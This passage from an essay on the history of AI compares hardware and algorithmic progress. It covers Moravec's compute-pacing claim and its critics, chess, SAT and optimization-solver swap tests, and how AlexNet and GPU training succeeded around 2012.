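If Moravec's 40 MIPS was typical, the Connection Machine is not a real counterexample, because AI laboratories never really had the thousand MIPS it offered them in 1986. The Fifth Generation is harder for him to explain. ICOT had plenty of money, and its programs made good use of hundreds of processors. Its largest machine ran logic programs thousands of times faster than a 1-MIPS workstation, but the programs did not become much more intelligent.

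Moravec could answer that 3,600 MIPS is only about 1/28,000 of his estimate for the brain, that ICOT finished its largest machines near the end of the project, and that it had cut the work on vision and speech, where he thought power mattered most. These are fair replies, so the project did not really test the pacing claim. It did test his 1976 statement that researchers already knew brute-force solutions to most AI problems, and they seem not to have known one for common-sense reasoning.

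Hanson, an economist, pointed out that if progress depends on the power of the typical researcher's computer, as the pacing claim holds, a government could speed it up by firing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. Moravec replied with a simple model. He assumed that 1,000 researchers each cost $100,000 a year and have computers that cost the same, and that computing power per dollar doubles every year. On these assumptions, each researcher has enough power for human-level AI in year 20. If the government fires half of them and spends the savings on hardware, the date moves to year 19. If it keeps only ten, they have the hardware in year 14.

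But Moravec did not think ten people could do enough trial and error in that time. Many contributions depend on luck, he wrote, "and luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". He thus conceded that the number of attempts limits progress, as hardware does. Hanson answered that the model needed a production function, a formula for the rate of discoveries given the number of researchers and the power of their machines.

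Later hardware also weakened the simplest version of Moravec's account. Grace (2015) reports that Moravec wrote in 2009 that a home computer had about 10,000 MIPS, ten thousand times what AI programs had in the 1980s. He still thought it would take another 20 or 30 years to close the gap with the brain.

### Were ideas or knowledge missing?

In 1983, nine years before the Fifth Generation project ended, McCarthy predicted its outcome. In his *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck*, he called building the parallel machines a straightforward engineering task and had little doubt that it would succeed. But he doubted that the project would make computers intelligent within ten years, because common sense required scientific discoveries that nobody could schedule. When he visited ICOT and asked who was working on common sense, the answer was "no-one".

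He also thought an Apollo-style project was the wrong model for AI. Apollo's managers had a fairly precise plan from the beginning, needed no new science, and could cut everything outside the plan. If nobody knows which research will matter, cutting everything outside a plan would be disastrous. This is a good argument against Moravec's Apollo-scale plan for a million processors, although Moravec did expect researchers to develop new algorithms along the way.

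The outcome supports McCarthy's view that AI lacked basic ideas. It does not show that the computers of the 1970s were fast enough, because the wrong program fails on a fast machine as well as a slow one. A better test of that claim is whether the programs that eventually worked could have run on the old machines. OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model of 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train. If one FLOP counts as one instruction, a 1-MIPS computer would have needed about ten billion years, and a CM-5 running at a trillion FLOP/s would have needed about 10,000 years. Even after training, the 1-MIPS machine would have taken about four days to produce each word, if it had enough memory. Better algorithms have since greatly reduced the computation such models need, and nobody can prove that a small program would not work, though nobody has found one in half a century.

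McCarthy wrote in *What is artificial intelligence?* that parallelism in itself "presents no advantages." This is correct in principle, since a single processor can do the work of many by doing their tasks in turn. He accepted that many processors are faster than one, but found parallel machines awkward to program and thought they were worth the trouble only when someone needed extreme speed. Moravec's struggle with the CM-2 shows how awkward the programming could be, although Bibel was amazed at how much parallel software ICOT's staff wrote in about two and a half years. McCarthy's point matters less now, because training a large neural network requires extreme speed that no single processor provides.

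Hanson suggested that knowledge might have been the bottleneck. Moravec's best examples of progress keeping pace with hardware were chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition. According to Hanson, many AI researchers had long avoided these fields because they seemed to need so much processing, which would make Moravec's examples a biased sample. Those researchers had chosen problems that seemed limited by how much a program knew, and they blamed their slow progress on the enormous amount of knowledge that someone would have to encode.

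Moravec replied that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs both trillions of operations per second and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson then asked whether faster hardware would speed up gathering that knowledge. Moravec answered only that he thought computer power was the pacing factor under current circumstances.

Hanson's suggestion fits the Fifth Generation well. A faster inference machine draws conclusions sooner from the facts and rules it has, but if people have to write those facts and rules, the knowledge base grows only as fast as they can write. The suggestion also fits the CM-1, whose 65,536 processors had only about 32 megabytes of memory in total. Later language models have made the contrast between knowledge and speed much less sharp, because they get their knowledge by training on huge amounts of text, and a developer with more processors can therefore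 give a model more knowledge. The researchers Hanson described were right that a program needs to know a great deal, but they were mistaken if they thought people would have to write it all down.

Wlodzislaw Duch, a computational intelligence researcher at Nicholas Copernicus University in Poland, was surprised by the emphasis on speed in Moravec's essay. He pointed out that the Fifth Generation project had advertised its LIPS (logical inferences per second), "and not much came out of it". He thought speed was necessary, but so was the proper machine structure. In his view, AI still had to solve how to represent complex knowledge, time and space, how to build huge stores of common sense, and perhaps how to give a program a body.

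Moravec replied by asking whether a mouse could achieve human intelligence. A mouse's brain is only a thousand times smaller than a person's, whereas he thought computers had fallen short by a factor of a hundred million. This is a good argument that hardware is necessary, but Duch had already granted that. Duch's general claim fits the parallel machines and everything that came later, partly because it is so modest. His list of missing pieces has held up less well, since language models picked up a great deal of common sense without a body or a hand-built store of facts.

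### Will software always lag behind?

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist known for his work on virtual reality, argued more broadly in *One Half a Manifesto* (2000) that hardware was improving exponentially but programmers were not getting much better at writing large programs. Their software became slower and more bloated as processors got faster, which used up the gain, and a small mistake could still crash the whole system. Lanier admitted that speech recognition and translation had improved, but he saw no reason to expect that faster chips would lead to intelligent programs.

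Thinking Machines had some of this trouble. When its engineers rewrote the system software for the CM-200, a later version of the CM-2, the machine ran three to five times faster. The Fifth Generation fits Lanier's account less well, because Bibel saw ICOT's large systems run without problems in the demonstrations. ICOT's engineers could write reliable software, but they didn't know what kind of software would be intelligent. Neural networks have since weakened Lanier's argument as a forecast for AI, because people write only the training code, not what the network learns.

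Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011) that faster hardware would not be enough because advanced AI software required a scientific understanding of human thought. They expected this understanding to come slowly because the more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialized knowledge and complicated theories they need to go further. They called this the complexity brake. The article responded to Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who had forecast that machine intelligence would transform civilization by 2045. Allen and Greaves thought people would still be wondering about such a transformation at the end of the century.

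Kurzweil replied the same month in *Don't Underestimate the Singularity*. He argued that the brain's design could not be as complicated as they feared, because the human genome compresses to only about 50 million bytes of information and the brain repeats the same patterns. He also pointed out that IBM's Watson, which had just beaten two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, had gotten much of its knowledge by processing documents, and he denied that algorithms were standing still.

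The genome argument limits how long the recipe for a brain can be. It doesn't show that the recipe is easy to find, and a brain also needs years of experience. But the example of Watson was closer to what happened next. Allen and Greaves were right that running existing programs on faster machines would not be enough, as ICOT had already found, but wrong that the science of human thought had to come first. The complexity brake may well slow neuroscience, but engineers didn't need a theory of how people discuss things to build language models that can discuss almost any subject.

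### McCarthy's expectations for chess and Go

McCarthy thought understanding would eventually replace computation. He wrote that whenever computers need a lot of computation to match people, their programmers do not understand the mechanisms the task requires. Brute-force successes could not refute this claim, because he would count each one as more evidence that the programmers lacked understanding. His expectations for chess and Go are more useful because they could turn out to be wrong.

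In 2007 John McCarthy complained that chess programs made up for a lack of understanding by doing far more computation than they should need, in some cases many millions of times more. He expected researchers to build human-level programs that did far less computation once they understood the mechanisms better. Go programs still played very badly. People seem to divide a Go position into parts, analyze each one, and then work out how they interact, and no program could do this well. McCarthy called this a "scandalous weakness" that AI research would sooner or later overcome.

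The forecast for chess came true quickly. In 2009 a program on a mobile phone won a strong tournament in Buenos Aires while examining about 20,000 positions a second, a ten-thousandth of Deep Blue's rate. Its programmers had found better ways to skip unpromising moves and judge positions, but they had not worked out how a human grandmaster thinks.

AlphaGo, a Go program by the Google company DeepMind, beat the leading professional Lee Sedol in 2016. It used neural networks, trained on human games and on games it played against itself, to pick out promising moves and estimate which side was ahead. Its successor AlphaZero learned both Go and chess from the rules alone. It won a chess match against Stockfish, the leading conventional program, while examining about 80,000 positions a second, compared with about 70 million for Stockfish.

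McCarthy was right about both games if we count only positions. But AlphaZero did far more arithmetic on each position, and during training it used 5,000 specialized chips just to play games against itself. Much of the computation had moved from playing to learning. DeepMind's researchers had to invent the training method, but they didn't have to work out how a strong player divides up the board.

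## What happens when old programs get new machines?

Deep Blue and AlphaZero ran different programs on different hardware, so comparing them does not show which contributed more. A swap test changes one at a time. Researchers run an old program on a new computer to measure what the hardware adds, and a new program on an old computer to measure what the algorithm adds. If effective compute is hardware multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, a faster computer should speed up both programs by the same factor. If the new program gains more, part of its advantage comes from fitting the new machine better.

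### Chess on slower and faster computers

Chess is convenient for this test because players already have a common scale of strength. A player whose Elo rating is D points above an opponent's can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

points per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 0.64, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91. Kasparov's rating was about 2,850 when he lost to Deep Blue in 1997.

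IBM relied heavily on hardware for that match. Deep Blue had 30 general-purpose processors and 480 special chess chips, according to *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips* (Hsu, 1999). An ordinary computer would have needed up to 40,000 instructions to do a chip's work on one position. At Deep Blue's 200 million positions a second, that comes to as much as 8 million MIPS, more than twice Moravec's estimate. Hsu thought anyone willing to pay for more of the same chips could build a machine over a hundred times faster.

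In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) tested how little hardware a better chess program would have needed to match Kasparov. He used Stockfish 8, a free program from 2016, limited the number of positions it could examine, and had it play 10,000 games against slower copies of itself and older programs. It reached Kasparov's level at 68 MIPS, about the speed of a 486 desktop chip from 1994. With the right program, a desktop computer could have matched the world champion three years before Deep Blue did. Hippke estimated that modern chess algorithms reduce the compute needed by a factor of 100 to 1,000, equivalent to slightly more than ten years of hardware progress.

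Hippke did not use a real 486, and his simulated one had a modern amount of memory. Still, the result is a small-scale example of the hardware overhang that McCarthy saw in AI as a whole. It doesn't cover machines as slow as the ones McCarthy had in mind, since 68 MIPS is about a hundred times the speed of a PDP-10. Hippke also found that the modern program's advantage shrank on the slowest machines. Leela Chess Zero, which uses a neural network, did worse than Stockfish 8 on old hardware and needed about twice the compute to reach a rating of 3,000.

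In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2021) proposed comparing an old chess program with a new one on both old and new hardware. The first test measures how little compute the new program needs to beat the old program running on the old machine. The second measures how much extra compute the old program needs to beat the new program running on the new machine. In his example, the new program might need only 1 percent of the old hardware, while the old program might need 10,000 times the new hardware. Of that 10,000-fold gap, a factor of 100 would come from the algorithm being better even on the old machine, and the other factor of 100 would come from adaptation to larger machines.

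Hippke (2021), in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, tried the second measurement. He ran Rebel 6, a program from the 1990s, on a modern computer against Stockfish. It lost all 1,000 games, which shows that it was much weaker but not by how much. He then compared a 2013 version of Stockfish with a 2021 version. Good desktop computers had become about 8 times faster in those years, but the 2013 version needed 32 times the compute to match the 2021 version.

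With 8 times the compute, the old version gained 189 Elo points. The new version was 379 points ahead on an independent rating list and 631 points ahead in the Stockfish team's own tests. Hippke divided 189 by each of these gaps and concluded that compute explains 30 to 50 percent of the progress and algorithms explain the rest.

This probably overstates hardware's share. Both gaps compare the two versions at equal computing power, so the 189 points from faster computers should be added to them. The total gain is then 568 or 820 points, and hardware accounts for a third of it or slightly less than a quarter. Counting doublings gives a similar answer, with three from hardware (8 = 2³) and five from software (32 = 2⁵). All these figures come from very fast games. The 2021 version also includes a small neural network, and the computation used to train it counts as software in this test.

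Over a longer period, the split looks more even. Grace (2013) found in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* that chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year for four decades. Her data were noisy but consistent with hardware accounting for about half of the gain.

### A contest between logic solvers

Solving a satisfiability problem means finding out whether any combination of true and false values meets a set of logical conditions. Suppose that A or B must be true, that C must be true if A is, and that B and C can't both be true. Setting A and C to true and B to false works. Each additional variable doubles the number of combinations, so a problem with 100 variables has about 10³⁰ combinations. Real problems can have far more variables.

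*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) compared two teams of programs. One team had three solvers from 1996 to 2003, running on a 2019 computer. The other had three solvers from 2016 to 2019, running on a 1999 Pentium III. Each solver had 15 minutes and 512 megabytes of memory for each of 200 problems. The researchers also ran the old solvers on the old computer and the new solvers on the new one.

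| Solver | Problems solved on the 1999 computer | Problems solved on the 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| At least one old solver | 87 | 124 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |
| At least one new solver | 124 | 198 |

As a group, the new solvers on the old computer solved 124 problems, the same number as the old solvers on the new computer. Individually, the new solvers averaged 94 problems and the old ones 80, so Fichte and colleagues saw a slight advantage for software.

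The old solvers managed 87 problems on the old computer. New hardware alone added 37, new solvers alone also added 37, and the two together added 111. A third of the combined gain therefore appeared only when both changed, and there is no obvious way to divide that third between hardware and solvers. This extra gain may partly reflect the choice of problems, because a second speedup can bring more of them under the 15-minute limit than the first did.

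The rankings are better evidence that programs and machines have to fit each other. MapleSat19 was the best solver on the new computer but the worst of the three new solvers on the old one. Fichte and colleagues suspect that heavy tuning for modern hardware is one reason. Among the old solvers, twenty years of hardware progress let Grasp solve only 3 more problems and siege 56 more.

The contest also included programs by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who had implemented methods from several periods in a uniform style, without hardware-specific tricks. The basic method, which is the oldest, guesses a value for one variable, works out the consequences, and backs up when it reaches a contradiction. Clause learning, which took over in the late 1990s, also works out which guesses caused the contradiction and adds a condition that rules out repeating the mistake. Knuth's basic program solved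 6 problems on the old computer and 4 on the new one, so the faster machine did not help. His clause-learning program went from 31 to 98. But when a separate program simplified the problems first, the basic method went from 4 to 45. How much a faster machine helps can therefore depend heavily on small differences between programs.

Every solver in the contest used a single processor, because the old computer could not have run a parallel program well. So the contest measured the value of faster processors, but it provides little evidence about the value of using more of them.

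### From 82 years to one minute

The best-known figure for algorithmic progress comes from linear programming, a method of finding the best plan within fixed limits. A factory might use it to decide how much of each product to make with its materials and machine hours, if costs and profits rise in proportion to the quantities. *Designing a Digital Future* (2010), a report by the US president's science advisers (PCAST), cites an example from the optimization expert Martin Grötschel. As *algorithms vs moores law* (2015) quotes it, a production-planning model that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about one minute in 2003. Processors contributed a factor of about 1,000 to this 43-million-fold improvement, and algorithms contributed a factor of about 43,000.

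The 82 years is a calculated figure, apparently based on measurements reported by the solver company Gurobi (2017). On the same Pentium 4 computer, a 1988 version of the solver CPLEX took 29.8 days and a 2003 version took 59.1 seconds, making the newer version about 43,500 times faster. Multiplying 29.8 days by 1,000 to account for the slower processors of 1988 gives 82 years. The model had about 1.6 million variables, so an ordinary computer of 1988 probably couldn't have held it in memory.

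The split is also more even when counted in doublings, since a factor of 1,000 is about 10 doublings and a factor of 43,000 is about 15. Grace thought Grötschel had very likely chosen the example for its large speedup. An earlier study of linear programming, covering 1987 to 2001, found that machines and algorithms each contributed a factor of about 1,000.

Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, found smaller gains for the next two decades. They measured hardware progress by running the same old program on a Pentium III and on a modern desktop computer, which was about 20 times faster. To measure algorithmic progress, they ran old and new solvers on the modern computer and compared the fastest old result with the fastest new one for each problem. They could not test the new solvers on the old machines because the new solvers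 don't run on them.

For linear programming, the algorithms had become about 9 times faster, so hardware contributed more. In mixed-integer programming, some of the answers must be whole numbers, since a company can't open half a warehouse, for example. The solver therefore splits the problem into branches, one with the warehouse open and one with it closed, and drops any branch that cannot lead to the best plan. The new algorithms for these problems were about 50 times faster, so they contributed more than hardware did. With both gains combined, solving became about 180 times faster for linear problems and 1,000 times faster for mixed-integer ones.

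These averages cover only problems that the old solvers could finish within a day. Of 240 mixed-integer problems in a benchmark collection from 2017, 149 were too hard for every old solver, even on the modern computer. The new solvers typically solved them in less than two minutes. The true speedup on these problems can't be calculated, because nobody knows how long the old programs would have taken. Koch and colleagues showed that one can get almost any average speedup by choosing how to score the failures. The average for the whole collection is 37 with a one-hour limit and each failure counted as one hour, but 8,125 with a 24-hour limit and each failure counted as 2,400 hours.

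The old solvers would have solved few additional problems on a machine several times faster, because only 14 problems took them between two hours and a day. Better algorithms made most of the hard problems solvable, although the developers had also tuned the new solvers on this collection, which somewhat exaggerates their progress.

Extra processors help a mixed-integer solver mainly by letting it explore several branches at once, but better algorithms leave fewer branches to explore. One problem took 32 hours with an old solver on the Pentium III and less than 3 seconds with a new one on the modern desktop. The number of branches had fallen from 28,354 to 1, so additional processors would have had no other branches to explore. Koch and colleagues concluded that hardware and algorithmic progress no longer reinforce each other as well as they used to in this field. As of 2020, the leading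 solvers did not use graphics chips. These chips are good at arithmetic on full tables of numbers, but the tables in optimization problems are mostly zeros.

### Are these problems typical?

PCAST used the linear programming example to support a claim about progress in "many areas". In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) objected that one kind of solver couldn't support such a broad conclusion. They collected 113 families of algorithms from 57 textbooks, where a family contains all the methods for solving the same problem exactly. They compared how the number of steps grows with problem size, n, rather than running the programs.

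As with the treecode for simulating gravity, a better method helps more on larger problems. Sorting a list of n items by comparing every pair takes about n² steps, while a better method takes about n × log₂ n. The better method needs about 100 times fewer steps for a thousand items and about 50,000 times fewer for a million.

Sherry and Thompson found that 18 percent of algorithm families had improved faster than hardware for problems of size one thousand, 30 percent for size one million and 43 percent for size one billion. Nearly half had barely improved at any size, while 14 percent had improved by more than 1,000 percent a year, usually because someone had replaced a method whose work grew exponentially with problem size. The share of progress that came from algorithms therefore depends on the problem and its size.

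Grace's survey covers less ground but uses results from actual programs. Across satisfiability, games, factoring, physics simulation, optimization and machine learning, she judged the gains from algorithms to be roughly 50 to 100 percent as large as those from hardware. She also warned that the selection of problems could bias the estimates. In regular satisfiability competitions, solvers improved by only 5 to 15 percent a year, but in a list of problems a researcher compiled to illustrate progress, the time for one problem fell from 1,805 seconds in 1994 to a hundredth of a second in 2001. Her physics figures came from a report arguing for more support for such simulations. She thought easily measured abilities might improve faster than the vaguer ones people care about.

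One reader of Christiano's proposal made a different complaint about selection. He argued that chess has a long record of steady progress because nobody ever found a breakthrough that solved it at once, and that it is little evidence about problems that went from impossible to easy within a few years. Christiano replied that machine learning also advances through many small tricks, and that the remedy for relying on one field is to study several. This reasonably defends the chess experiments, but adding satisfiability and linear programming doesn't fully answer the complaint, because in all three fields people could state exactly what counted as a solution before they had a good way of finding one, and they had a slow method from the start.

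A swap test needs an old program that works at least a little. Chess programs of the 1970s worked that well, but no program of that time would have understood ordinary conversation on any machine, so there is no such program to run on a new one. Swap tests therefore leave out the problems for which McCarthy thought new ideas mattered most, so they probably make hardware look more useful for AI in general than it was.

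With neural networks, it is also hard to say what counts as part of the program. Another reader pointed out that the Go program KataGo plays at a strong amateur level on a single processor core, even with almost no search. Older Go programs could not play that well even on large clusters. In a swap test, the whole difference would be attributed to software. But KataGo, like AlphaZero, learned by playing against itself, and training such a network on twenty-year-old machines would not have been practical. Anyone who copies the finished network to an old computer is also copying the results of all the computation used to train it.

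## What made neural networks succeed in 2012?

A fair comparison of hardware and algorithms for neural networks has to look at training runs. Between 2011 and 2013, three teams trained large networks on images with very different hardware. At Google, Le, Ranzato and colleagues used a thousand ordinary machines (*Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, 2011). At the University of Toronto, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained the network now called AlexNet on two graphics cards made for video games (*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, 2012). At Stanford, Coates, Huval and colleagues used three machines full of graphics cards to train a network with almost twice as many parameters as Google's (*Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, 2013). Andrew Ng worked on both the Google and the Stanford systems.

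| | Le and colleagues, Google | Krizhevsky and colleagues, Toronto | Coates and colleagues, Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 1,000 machines with 16,000 processor cores | 2 graphics cards | 3 machines with 12 graphics cards |
| Parameters | 1 billion | 60 million | 1.8 billion |
| Training images | 10 million video frames, without labels | 1.2 million labeled photographs | 10 million video thumbnails, without labels |
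| Training time | 3 days | 5 to 6 days | A couple of days |
| Task | Tell faces from other images | Name the object, out of 1,000 kinds | Tell faces from other images |
| Result | 81.7% correct | Right name among its five best guesses for 81.8% of images | 88.2% correct |

The Google and AlexNet results measure different things, though the scores look almost identical. On Google's face test, always answering "no face" would have scored 64.8 percent. On AlexNet's test, five random guesses among 1,000 names would include the right one 0.5 percent of the time.

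### What 16,000 cores learned

The Google team wanted to know whether a network could learn to detect faces without anyone telling it which pictures contained one. They used an autoencoder, a network that turns an image into the activity of its artificial neurons and then tries to rebuild the image from that activity. Training reduced the sum of two terms:

(difference between the image and its reconstruction)² + 0.1 × (total activity of small groups of neurons)

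The second term favors descriptions in which few groups are active, so neurons tend to specialize. The researchers then tested each neuron on 37,000 images to see whether its activity separated faces from everything else. The best neuron was 81.7 percent accurate, and others responded to cat faces and human bodies. When the team removed the training frames in which a standard program had found a face, accuracy on faces fell to 72.5 percent.

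The team also gave other learning methods 1,000 machines for three days. Two simpler autoencoders scored 72.3 and 70.9 percent on faces, and K-means, which sorts images into groups of similar ones, scored 72.5. All three did worse than an untrained method, which scored 74 percent by comparing each test image with 100,000 randomly chosen patches and keeping the patch that worked best. K-means was at a disadvantage because the team shrank its images to save computation. Still, this is good evidence against the sufficiency claim, since the same machines were nearly useless for this task with the wrong algorithm.

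### Why a graphics card suits a neural network

A graphics card has to do the same arithmetic on millions of points many times a second. An ordinary processor uses much of its chip to keep data nearby and decide what to do next, while a graphics chip uses more of its space for arithmetic. The card that Raina, Madhavan and Ng tested in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (2009) had 240 small cores and could manage thousands of tasks at once.

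Each neuron in a neural network multiplies its inputs by its parameters and adds up the results. For a whole layer and a batch of images, this amounts to multiplying two large tables of numbers, and a graphics chip can calculate each entry of the answer independently. The Connection Machine had also applied one instruction to thousands of pieces of data, but a laboratory could buy a graphics card at a price that video game players had helped to bring down.

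In tests by Raina and colleagues, a graphics card trained networks 12 to 72 times as fast as a dual-core processor, and it helped most with the largest networks. Training a network with 45 million parameters on a million examples took 29 minutes instead of more than a day. Scherer and Behnke also used graphics cards in *Accelerating Large-scale Convolutional Neural Networks with Parallel Graphics Multiprocessors* (2009), because they judged ordinary processors too slow for training on large sets of detailed images.

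Moving data to and from the graphics card was the bottleneck. When Raina and colleagues multiplied two 1,000-by-1,000 tables of numbers, the arithmetic took only 0.5 percent of the time and the transfers took the rest. They therefore kept all the parameters on the card throughout training, so the network had to fit in the card's memory.

Google chose ordinary processors partly for this reason. Dean, Corrado and colleagues pointed out in *Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks* (2012) that graphics cards typically had less than 6 gigabytes of memory and lost most of their advantage on larger networks. Their cluster also trained a speech network in less than a tenth of the time one graphics card needed. But they wanted the shortest training time regardless of the resources it took, while a university laboratory had to consider the cost.

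The Stanford team got around the memory limit by dividing the neural network among 12 cards. Ethernet was too slow to connect the machines, because copying 250 million parameters from one to another would have taken at least 8 seconds, while a card could do its calculations for an image in milliseconds. So they bought InfiniBand, a much faster kind of connection used in supercomputers.

The Stanford researchers also had to change their program. Their first code reached 300 gigaflops on cards capable of more than 1,000. In Google's design, each neuron receives input from only a small part of the image, so the table of parameters is mostly zeros, which is also an obstacle in optimization problems. The researchers grouped neurons that received input from the same part, which replaced the table with many small, full ones. The main operations then ran at about 700 to 890 gigaflops, more than twice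 as fast on the same cards. The gain came from the program, though it would have been much smaller on another kind of chip.

The Register's *Google Brain king slashes cost of AI gear* (2013) described the result as a way for "cash-strapped" institutions to do this kind of research. The smaller system did at least as well as Google's on faces and bodies, but slightly worse on cats.

### What was old and what was new in AlexNet

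Much of AlexNet dated from the 1980s. Backpropagation became widely known in 1986, when Hinton and two colleagues showed that it could train networks with several layers. Yann LeCun, who had worked with Hinton in Toronto, then used it to train convolutional networks to read handwritten digits. A convolutional network slides a small grid of parameters across the image and checks for the same pattern everywhere, so it doesn't have to learn separately what an edge looks like in each corner. Google's network learned separate parameters for each position, which is one reason it had so many more parameters than AlexNet.

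Krizhevsky and colleagues considered their choice of neuron the most important of AlexNet's unusual features. Older networks passed each neuron's total through an S-shaped curve such as tanh, which is nearly flat for large inputs. Where the curve is flat, a change in the parameters barely changes the output, so learning slows down. AlexNet used rectified units instead:

f(x) = max(0, x)

A rectified unit leaves a positive total unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. In a test with a smaller network, rectified units reached the same training error six times as fast as tanh units. If the same ratio held for AlexNet, its training run of less than a week would have taken about a month with tanh.

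The other main problem was overfitting, in which a network memorizes its training examples instead of learning patterns that also apply to new ones. AlexNet had 60 million parameters and only 1.2 million training images, so it could easily overfit. One remedy was dropout, which switches off each neuron in certain layters with probability one half at every training step. A neuron then can't rely on any particular other neuron and has to learn something useful in combination with many different sets of neurons. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps, so this algorithmic improvement required more compute.

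Data augmentation was an older remedy for overfitting. The program cut random squares of 224 by 224 pixels from each 256 by 256 picture and sometimes flipped them left to right. This gave about 2,000 versions of every picture, although most were nearly the same. The computer's ordinary processor prepared them while the graphics cards worked on the previous batch, so they added no extra time. Without them, the team would have had to use a much smaller network.

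Krizhevsky split the network between two graphics cards because each had only 3 gigabytes of memory. Each card held half the neurons, and the cards exchanged data only at certain layers. This reduced the contest error by 1.2 percentage points compared with a network about half the size on one card. The gain came from the extra hardware, but it depended on the algorithm limiting the traffic between the cards.

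### A million labeled photographs

The third thing AlexNet needed was a large set of labeled images. Until shortly before, such sets had contained only tens of thousands. In 2006 Fei-Fei Li, later a professor at Stanford, began to collect pictures for every noun in English. Her group took them from the web and paid online workers to label them. This collection, ImageNet, grew to more than 15 million images in about 22,000 categories. An annual contest that began in 2010 used part of it, with 1,000 categories. The historian Hansen Hsu (2025) writes in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* that programs made little progress in the first two years.

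The ImageNet contest counted an error when the right label was not among a program's five best guesses. AlexNet won in 2012 with an error rate of 15.3 percent, while the runner-up had 26.2 percent. The winning entry averaged the answers of seven networks, two of which had first trained on all of ImageNet. A single network, trained on two graphics cards in less than a week, had an error rate of 18.2 percent and would also have won easily.

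Researchers had trained convolutional networks on graphics cards before 2012. In 2011 DanNet, a network by Dan Cireşan and others in Switzerland, won four image recognition contests. But it used smaller datasets and, according to Hansen Hsu, did not change the field. In a 2017 reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton called Li's dataset the "essential missing ingredient".

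Computer vision researchers switched to neural networks within a year or two. By 2015 the error rate had fallen by another factor of three, bringing it close to human performance on still images, according to the 2017 reprint. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, attributes progress in image classification about equally to compute and algorithms, and to a lesser extent to data.

### An old method that finally had enough hardware?

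Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton gave a version of the hardware explanation in 2017. They wrote that many researchers had concluded in the 1980s that deep networks were too hard to train, when the networks actually needed "far more labeled data and hugely more computation". In 2012 they had already expected better results "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets" (a GPU is the chip on a graphics card).

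Epoch AI estimates that training a 1989 convolutional network for reading zip codes took 1.5 × 10¹² FLOP and that training AlexNet took 4.7 × 10¹⁷, about 300,000 times as much. Training AlexNet, like training GPT-3, was therefore far beyond the old machines that McCarthy thought were fast enough. A 1-MIPS workstation would have needed about 15,000 years to train AlexNet.

The fastest supercomputer of 1997 could have done the same arithmetic in about four days at full speed. So the hardware existed 15 years earlier, but a graduate student could not have afforded it, and ImageNet did not exist yet. The pacing claim fits the episode fairly well if "available hardware" means hardware that ordinary researchers can afford, but it leaves out ImageNet's labels, which people supplied.

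The method was also partly new. Nobody reported training a plain 1980s network on the same graphics cards and images, so the exact value of the newer parts is unknown. But the team found substantial overfitting without dropout or data augmentation, and faster cards would not have fixed that.

### Did two cards beat 16,000 cores?

The other reading is that AlexNet succeeded because of a better algorithm, since it needed only two graphics cards while Google's network used 16,000 cores. The best-known results don't show this, because Google's network learned without labels and AlexNet learned from them. But both teams also tested their networks on a version of ImageNet with about 10,000 categories. Google's network named 19.2 percent of the images correctly on its first guess, or 16.1 percent when it skipped the training without labels and used only ImageNet. A version of AlexNet with one more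 layer, also trained only on ImageNet, got 32.6 percent. The teams divided the images differently, but such differences usually changed the results only slightly, so a better design probably explains much of the gap.

Epoch AI puts the Google run at 6.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, only slightly more than AlexNet's, so AlexNet's use of fewer processors doesn't mean it needed far less computation. Both figures are rough and may not cover the tests with 10,000 categories. If they are right, each Google core averaged about 145 million FLOP/s and each of Krizhevsky's cards about 500 billion, roughly 3,400 times as much. Google's cores must have spent much of their time on something other than useful arithmetic. AlexNet used two processors and Google 16,000 mostly because the hardware was of different kinds. The Stanford system confirms this, since it ran much the same algorithm as Google's on 12 cards.

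The Stanford team also tried more hardware without a better algorithm. They trained a network with 11 billion parameters, six times as many as before, on up to 16 machines. It did worse than the smaller network on all three tests, scoring 86.5 percent on faces, down from 88.2 percent. Coates and colleagues thought networks of this size might need new algorithms.

The case for better algorithms is strongest for the contest itself. AlexNet's rivals had the same labeled images and could have bought the same two graphics cards, so the Toronto team won because of how it used them. But Krizhevsky needed the cards to find out what worked. He spent about a year adjusting and retraining the network on a computer in his bedroom at his parents' house, enough time for about 60 full runs. If ordinary processors had been 12 to 72 times slower, as in the 2009 tests, a single run would have taken between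 two months and a year.

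## How far can one model's training be spread over processors?

Krizhevsky divided AlexNet between two GPUs. Thirteen years later, Meta trained its language model Llama 4 on more than 100,000 GPUs in several buildings, according to *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026). Getting that many processors to work on one model is itself an algorithmic problem, because some of the work can't be divided and the processors have to keep exchanging results.

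The basic limit is Amdahl's law, named after the IBM computer designer Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967. Suppose a job takes one hour on one processor. A fraction p of the work divides evenly among N processors, and the rest has to run on a single one. The undivided part still takes 1 − p hours, and the divided part takes p/N hours. The speed-up is the old time divided by the new:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

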